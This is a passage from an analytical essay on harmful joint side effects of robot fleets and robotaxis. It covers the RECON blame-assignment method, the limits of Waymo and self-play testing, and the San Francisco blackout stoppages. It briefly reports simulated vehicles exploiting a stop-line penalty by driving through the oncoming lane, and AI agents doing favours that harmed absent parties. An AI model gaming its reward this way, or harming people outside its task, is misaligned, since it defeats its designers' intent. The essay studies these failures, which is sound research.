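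RECON and two extended versions, which use machine learning to predict blame in new situations, produced lower penalties than the other methods in all three settings. For this comparison, each method changed the policies of only half the robots. Changing all of them reduced the penalty further, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider that impractical for a large system. In some cases, harm remained because a robot could not avoid it without doing its task worse.

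RECON computes the robots' policies before they start work, which for 100 robots took about 12 minutes in the warehouse and nearly three and a half hours in the kitchen. This delay is acceptable for a fixed set of tasks but awkward in a real warehouse, where robots constantly get new errands. The versions that predict blame could help, because they do not need to have encountered each situation before.

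The same formula guided the robots and scored the result, so these simulations show only that RECON lowers the penalty its designers gave it, not whether workers would find the building easier to move around in.

Another test used two small wheeled robots on a floor whose layout made some side effects unavoidable. The table gives the average share of states in which a side effect occurred, with the standard deviation.

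| Method | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| Each robot considers only its task | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
| RECON, extended version | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

The difference reward compares the joint result with and without a given robot, much as Psarou and colleagues re-ran each simulated day without one car. Using this reward made almost no difference here. RECON cut the share of harmful states by about three-quarters, far more than the results varied between runs. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think the considerate reward did worse than no remedy because the joint penalty is smaller when there are few robots, which made each robot less cautious.

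The result is weaker evidence about combined effects than it appears, because one robot could cause harm by itself. According to the project page for *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, the paper's later title, the penalty applied when "either or both" robots carried boxes over marked spots. An ordinary penalty for driving over a marked spot might therefore have worked as well.

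### Does the penalty fit the harm?

The logarithmic penalty has a similar problem. RECON's assumption is that a robot acting alone causes little or no harm. But in the corridor example, the penalty is 6.93 points for one big shelf, 10.99 for two and 13.86 for three, so the first robot accounts for half of the penalty for three.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose a logarithmic penalty because harm levels off as the number of robots grows. If ten robots already block a corridor, an eleventh makes little difference. This is reasonable for large numbers but wrong for the first few robots, which matter most for a combined effect. If a corridor is passable with one big shelf in it but blocked with three, removing two shelves solves the problem, yet the penalty falls by only half.

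Choudhury and colleagues used a more suitable penalty for their painting robots. Two or more robots in a corridor incur a penalty of 5 points, or 10 if a person is nearby, while a single robot incurs none. RECON could probably use such a penalty too, since its blame formula does not require a logarithm.

### What the monitor has to know

Someone must describe the harm to the monitor before RECON can start, so RECON can reduce known side effects but not discover new ones. If nobody has specified that blocked corridors are harmful, the monitor calculates a penalty of zero and leaves the robots' policies as they are.

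People's feedback could supply part of this knowledge. Choudhury and colleagues simulated a person who approves or disapproves of joint actions, and trained a program to predict the person's answers in new situations. With enough questions, this halved the side effects of the painting robots. But the simulated person never made a mistake, and real harmful combinations may be rare. If one joint situation in 10,000 is harmful, 500 randomly chosen questions have only about a 5 per cent chance of including a harmful one.

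An operator who already knows about the harm may have a simpler remedy. The central planner in most robot warehouses could reserve a corridor for one big shelf at a time, as it reserves single squares. RECON would be more useful where no such planner exists, for example if robots from several manufacturers shared a floor.

The assumption that robots do not affect each other's tasks is also doubtful, because robots on a crowded floor slow each other down, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. A robot that leaves a corridor to make room for workers may delay robots elsewhere, and RECON's model leaves out that delay.

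RECON also excludes catastrophic harm, and it accepts any side effect that a robot cannot avoid while doing its task well enough. That may be tolerable when a worker has to walk round a shelf, but not when robots block a fire exit or hold up an ambulance, as robotaxis did in San Francisco. In such cases, avoiding harm would have to take priority over the task.

Dividing a joint penalty creates another difficulty, because each robot then plans without knowing where the others are. RECON attaches the blame to the robot's own state, such as carrying a big shelf in a certain corridor, so the robot may avoid taking big shelves through that corridor even when no other robot is there.

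Robots may also overreact. Suppose two robots together incur a penalty of 10 in a corridor, and a detour carries a penalty of 1 for each robot that takes it. It would be best for only one robot to take the detour, but if each expects a penalty of 5 in the corridor, both will take it, slack permitting. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) derives the same kind of error for a machine with two broken parts. When the machine needs only one working part, two common ways of splitting a joint reward still lead to repairing both. The same methods give the right answer when the machine needs both parts. Changing the policies of only half the robots, as in the RECON tests, limits this overreaction but does not guarantee that the right robots make way.

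Letting robots respond only to others nearby does not fully solve the problem either. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024) describes agents that affect each other only at close range and can see only a limited distance. If the penalties for coming together are heavy, the agents can get stuck moving back and forth. The paper proposes giving them a memory. Without one, two robots could get stuck shuffling at the entrance to a corridor because of a penalty meant to keep it clear.

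### Newer methods since 2025

RECON appeared at a robotics conference in May 2025, and newer work addresses several of its limits. A follow-up by the same group, *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), studies priorities that change with the situation. A warehouse could use this idea to prioritize deliveries on an ordinary day and keeping corridors clear during a fire alarm.

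*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2025) traces how one agent's action affects the result through the later actions of others, and uses the Shapley value to divide that effect among them. RECON's penalty depends only on the current state, so if a robot caused a jam and drove away ten minutes ago, RECON would divide the blame among the robots still in the jam. The newer method is better suited to such delayed effects, but its tests used a grid world and a sepsis treatment simulator, not a robot fleet.

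*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system that monitors agents while they operate. The system records their interactions, looks for sudden changes in behaviour, estimates which agents are responsible and then adjusts those agents' rewards or policies. To estimate responsibility, it approximates a version of the Shapley value from a small sample of possible groups of agents, because there are too many groups to evaluate them all.

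Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations with up to 100 agents, and some others with up to 500. The system reduced violations in 96 per cent of the conditions tested, but the median reduction was only 11.9 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with RECON's result for two robots, because up to a tenth of the agents in these simulations were deliberately disruptive. The accompanying mathematical guarantee is also weak, because it only establishes that the long-run share of violations stays below 100 per cent under certain conditions.

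Researchers have also tested side-effect penalties on teams of AI agents that write software. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines how an agent's favour for another team can harm a third team that is absent. A penalty reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the agents also did only 70.5 per cent of the favours requested, down from 77.5. Feedback about later consequences appeared to help agents find safer ways to do a favour instead of refusing it. Warehouse robots might also do better with a report of which joint actions blocked a corridor than with a penalty for entering it.

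Alqithami's system still depends on designers to list in advance the rules that agents must not break. It can detect that robots have started to block a first-aid room only if a designer thought to include a rule against it.

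## The record of training and testing: why joint effects are missed

Tests can reveal harms that nobody thought to list. To reveal a joint effect, though, a test needs many machines, enough time for trouble to build up, and the people or services the machines might obstruct. Most published methods for training and testing robotaxis use one automated car and a few seconds of traffic.

### Recorded driving and replay

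Waymo has released a large collection of short driving recordings, and many researchers outside the company train and test on it. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which won a Waymo contest, used about 487,000 training scenes of 9.1 seconds each. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) used 160,147 scenes of about the same length. One of California's two-minute stoppage events would last longer than 13 of these scenes played end to end.

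A developer can replay a recording with new software in control of the car, but the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video, and calls replay insufficient for that reason. The flaw matters even more for external effects than for collisions. If the new software stops the car in a live lane for a minute, the recorded traffic still arrives on time, passing through the car if necessary. The replay can show that the car stopped, but never the delay this would cause other traffic.

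### Simulated road users

Simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who react to the car remove that flaw. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public benchmark for them. Under the rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and must simulate 32 possible 8-second continuations. A scene can contain up to 128 road users, but only one is the automated car, so a second Waymo car on the same street would count as ordinary traffic.

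The benchmark compares simulated road users with real ones on how fast they moved, how close they came to each other, and whether they left the road or ran a red light. It ignores anything that enters the scene after the simulation starts, such as an ambulance that comes round the corner three seconds later.

These limits suit the benchmark's purpose of checking whether simulated people move like real ones. Waymo's internal simulations are much more extensive and cover tens of billions of miles. Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model, with artificial camera and laser-sensor views of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Engineers can also set the traffic lights in a scene, so they could presumably switch them off. But the published examples are all views from one car, and Waymo notes that longer scenes are harder to compute and to keep realistic, though it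 has built a more efficient version of the simulator for them.

### Training among copies of the same driver

In self-play, many copies of one policy drive among each other, and the policy learns from all their experiences. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple simulator that puts up to 150 road users on a map, all running the same policy. This comes closer than any other published training method to testing a whole fleet. In one exercise, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one, and after enough training every vehicle gets through. All traffic lights are off in 20 per cent of the training episodes, so the policy gets a lot of practice at crossing intersections without signals among copies of itself.

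The Gigaflow simulator could not have predicted the San Francisco jam of December 2025, because its cars never request help and it has no remote staff, mobile network or emergency vehicles. Its main measure of reliability, the average driving time between incidents, would also have missed the jam. The simulated cars averaged 17.5 years, but *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes these incidents as collisions or cars leaving the road, so an hour of gridlock involving 150 cars would not be counted.

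Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three public benchmarks. In one, based on Waymo's recordings, the policy drove through 44,097 scenes, or 98 hours of traffic, but no scene lasted longer than 8 seconds. Only one benchmark had routes that took several minutes.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across and episodes of 20 to 40 seconds. Their reward included a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so vehicles sometimes drove round it through the oncoming lane. These detours made up about 16 per cent of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers reviewed.

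The policy also became stuck in 17 per cent of the test scenarios. In some of them, it pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching, and both cars braked but neither made room. The reward favoured movement and reaching the next waypoint, so it did not encourage this standoff. A policy can therefore fail to resolve a deadlock even when the deadlock lowers its reward.

### Closed courses, release checks and pilots

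A company can stage dangerous situations with real cars on a closed course. Waymo tests on such courses as well as in simulation and on public roads, but it does not appear to have published how long the closed-course tests last or how many of its cars take part.

More is publicly known about how Waymo decides whether to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the company's twelve criteria. Most concern collisions, traffic rules or the process for finding faults. For example, one compares the car with a model of an attentive human driver in conflicts that another road user starts. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the criteria before a safety-relevant software update, a move into a new area or the introduction of a new vehicle.

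One criterion, "impeded progress", covers obstruction. Waymo predicts how often and for how long its cars will stop improperly, drive too slowly or need someone to retrieve them, and compares the result with target rates that depend on the planned size of the deployment. It considers stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles and collisions that a stop might cause. Waymo published this seven months before the blackout, so it was already testing for more than crashes.

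If 800 cars stop in a month, the rate of stops is the same whether they stop one by one or all at once. A target for that rate would catch the second case only if Waymo also limited simultaneous stops. Waymo has not published its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether it has set such a limit.

Favarò and colleagues also classify impeded progress under the car's behaviour and remote assistance under operations. Separate reviews check whether operations and incident management can support what a new release allows the cars to do, such as driving on freeways. The trouble in the blackout came from the cars' behaviour and operations together, and it is not public whether any review had considered that combination.

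Small pilots on public roads have real staff, networks and fire engines, but with few cars, the staff are rarely busy and the street around a stalled car is empty.

| Stage | Length of one test | Cars from the same fleet | Remote staff, network, emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving and replay | About 9 seconds | One | Not modelled |
| Public benchmark of simulated road users | 8 seconds | One | Not modelled |
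| Self-play (Sisask and colleagues) | 20–40 seconds | Up to 32 | Not modelled |
| Self-play (Gigaflow) | 8 seconds to several minutes in the benchmarks | Up to 150 in training | Not modelled |
| Closed course | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Small pilot | Weeks or months | A few dozen at most | Real, but lightly loaded |

### The reward of two factory robots

Studies of warehouse and factory robots have the same gaps. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, trained two mobile robots to collect finished parts from two machines and carry them to a drop-off area. The reward is the sum of eight terms:

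- rewards for collecting a part, for delivering it, and for moving towards a machine or the drop-off area
- penalties for starting a collision, for each moment a collision lasts, for leaving finished parts at the machines, and for the passing of time.

The arena measured 6 by 6 metres, and each training episode lasted 300 steps, or 15 seconds. In simulation the robots delivered 3.3 parts per episode out of a possible four. The researchers then ran the policy on two real robots, seven times for one minute each.

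No people appear in the training, so the reward has no penalty for making a worker wait, blocking a doorway or producing noise. The robots' laser scanners would detect a worker as an obstacle, and the policy might well steer the robots round the worker, but training never rewarded it for letting a person pass first. The study also assumes that some outside process keeps the machines supplied with raw material. If a person did that job, the penalty for uncollected parts would push the robots to keep the machines running, and the person would have to keep up, much like a picker at an Amazon workstation.

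These omissions are reasonable in a study of coordination, and the researchers do not present the system as ready for a factory with people in it. But an operator who adopted the reward unchanged would also adopt its omissions. Two robots are also too few to reveal a corridor that gets blocked only when three robots are in it.

### Five explanations for the gaps

Research on side effects usually starts from a reward that leaves the harm out. This explains the factory robots well, along with the simulated fleets that slowed human drivers by taking the best routes. Even RECON, which divides a joint penalty among robots, works only if someone specifies the harm first. But a missing reward term doesn't explain the best-documented street incidents well, because those came from rules that people wrote and that were sensible for one car. Waymo's cars waited at dark intersections because engineers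 had added confirmation checks as a precaution, and they honked at each other because they were programmed to honk at reversing vehicles.

Testing one car at a time explains more of the missed effects. A test with one Waymo car among human drivers cannot show Waymo cars honking at each other. Waymo's Critic, the software that reviews its driving, checks for unsafe or illegal manoeuvres, rough braking and jerky turns. Each of the roughly 20 cars that filled a Miami street could have passed such a review. Groups can be tested, though. Before the Interstate 24 experiment, researchers simulated several controlled cars together and dropped a plan for a single loop because 100 cars might have overloaded an exit.

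Some effects begin only above a certain fleet size, so a small pilot will not reveal them. Fleet size was probably decisive in the blackout, but that does not explain why nobody predicted the queue for remote staff. A few dozen cars in a small power cut would be enough to measure how often a car requests help. From that rate and the staff's capacity, an operator can calculate the fleet size at which a queue forms. Waymo had been through smaller outages, but began refining its checks for its current scale only after the large one. Either it had not done this calculation, or it had underestimated how often cars would request help when a third of the city had no power.

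*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company refines its performance targets as its deployment grows. A growing company may have to review its old precautions as well as its targets.

People also adapt to the machines, which drivers in recorded data cannot do. For example, fifty people can agree to each order a car to the same dead end, or drivers can learn to move into the gap that a cautious car leaves. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can also drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. *SHRED* (2026) tries to make simulated people more realistic by giving pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, goals and rewards, whereas in Gigaflow they move by the same equations as cars.

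This work improves how simulated people react within a scene, but not how a commuter changes route over several months. If many cars learn their routes at the same time, their learning can also be unstable. Adaptation therefore matters for forecasts of traffic and parking, but it had little to do with the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan.

The last explanation is that nobody records the harm, so developers can't learn from it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a process in which software called the Critic flags poor driving in the cars' recordings, other software generates better alternatives, and Waymo trains on these and tests the result in simulation before release. This process can catch a harm only if it leaves a trace in the recordings. For example, an ambulance that takes another street to avoid three stalled cars may never come within range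 of their cameras.

Missing records are probably a large part of the problem in warehouses, since American injury logs have no field for robots and operators don't disclose minor incidents. San Francisco, by contrast, had been keeping records of incidents on its streets for some time.

### What San Francisco's officials had foreseen

By August 2023, leaders of the city's transport and fire departments had reported dozens of stalled robotaxis, according to Fortune. They worried that such cars could get in the way of firefighters and police in life-threatening emergencies. The city's transport agencies wanted the CPUC to let the fleets expand in limited steps rather than grant unlimited permits.

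Waymo and Cruise had both asked to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. They answered the criticism mainly with their safety records, which included no deaths or life-threatening injuries. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved both requests by three votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, Genevieve Shiroma, first wanted more information about how the cars interfered with emergency crews.

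The officials' main prediction came true in the blackout. There is no sign that anyone at City Hall had predicted a queue for remote staff, but they did not need to know the cause to make the prediction. If cars sometimes stop and passers-by cannot move them, a larger fleet will block more streets, eventually including one that firefighters need to reach a fire.

The companies' answer addressed a different risk, because a fire chief cannot use a low crash rate to predict how often fire engines will be blocked.

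The CPUC reasonably objected that the city's dozens of reports did not establish a rate. That was a reason to make the missing data a condition of the permits, but the CPUC did not adopt rules on reporting stoppages until 15 months later. It could have approved the service, required the reports immediately and made further growth depend on the results. This would have kept most of the safety benefit, since the fleets were still small.

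The published tests therefore could not reveal that the vehicles would block emergency crews, but people outside the companies had already seen this happen. By contrast, there is no record of anyone predicting that Waymo cars would honk at each other in a car park.

### Staged releases and limits on growth

Staged release has been used longer than any other remedy. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo sends new software to part of the fleet first, city by city, and checks whether the cars perform as predicted. This limits how many cars can make a new mistake at once, and it should catch common faults quickly.

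Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault appears once in 10,000 car-days, 100 cars trying the software for a week have only about a 7 per cent chance of revealing it. In a fleet of 4,000, it would appear every two or three days. The school-bus fault of 2025 fits this pattern, since the first known violation came after the release was in wide use. Staged release also does nothing about problems that arise when the fleet grows but the software stays the same. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script, and a first stage on familiar streets would not include these situations.

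Limits on growth could deal with that. Waymo already sets a maximum fleet mileage with each approval and divides it among cities, but it does not publish the limits. There is little evidence on public limits. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's DMV had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet. About two months later, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits over a crash in which a car dragged a pedestrian, so the limit did not last long enough to show whether it reduced blockages. China froze new permits after the Wuhan stoppage, but the freeze came with no published figures on stoppages.

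A useful limit would depend on how many requests for help the staff can answer in the worst outage a city expects. The ratio on an ordinary day is the wrong basis, because one agent for 43 cars was enough until the blackout. Regulators would need figures that companies have been reluctant to release. Futurism reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, declined to tell a congressional hearing in February 2026 how many remote staff the company had. Waymo published the number on duty later that month, but not how often cars ask for help.

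In California, the CPUC could introduce such a rule through its approval process. When Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an expansion, it cited the DMV's approval of 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, and submitted a revised passenger safety plan. The CPUC could require a plan for support staff in the same filing. This would protect people outside the cars, who are not the main focus of a passenger plan. It would not prevent a stoppage like Wuhan's, where the cars had probably lost their connection.

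### Outage drills and fleet-scale simulation

A drill could test both kinds of failure. To test the staff, Waymo could replay the requests of 20 December to them at twice the original rate, as if they came from twice as many cars. No car would have to stop on a real street. Managers could also practice deciding when to suspend the service. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended it as soon as its cars began to have trouble. To test for a lost connection, a company could cut the link to a few dozen cars on a closed course and see where they stop.

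No robotaxi company appears to have published the results of a drill for hundreds of its cars stalling at once. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. This training should help a firefighter move one stalled car, but it does not test whether anyone will answer the firefighter's call when hundreds stall together.

The results of a lost-connection drill would be easier to judge if there were a minimum standard for where a car may stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for one for four years. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a car should reach when it cannot finish its trip. Smith wants to add a minimum requirement to that concept because of the jams in intersections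 and live lanes. The requirement would also prevent a company from counting a stop in the middle of an intersection as a success.

Simulating a whole fleet would not require the visual detail of Waymo's new simulator, so it would take less computing. A developer needs many cars over several hours to find a queue or a blocked street, but the cars can be simple boxes moving on a map. The 829 Waymo cars in the blacked-out area drove or stood there for at most about 9,100 car-hours in total. Gigaflow simulates that amount of driving in about a minute and a half on one eight-processor computer, but it uses thousands of small separate worlds, and one large connected city would take longer.

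Simple traffic models can also be fairly realistic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) tested SUMO, a widely used program in which vehicles follow written rules, on the 2024 version of Waymo's benchmark. SUMO scored 0.653 on a scale from 0 to 1, using far fewer parameters and much less computing power than simulators trained on data. The test covers only 8 seconds of movement, so it does not show that SUMO could accurately simulate a five-hour traffic jam.

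The harder part is deciding what to include besides the cars. A simulation of the blackout would have needed a limited number of remote agents, a rule for when cars send them requests, and ambulances trying to get through. None of these is difficult to program, and Waymo has the data to set realistic values. Amazon's DeepFleet and the routing studies from Kraków show that researchers can model large groups of machines, but neither includes support staff or emergency crews. Waymo may have run a simulation that does, but it has not published one.
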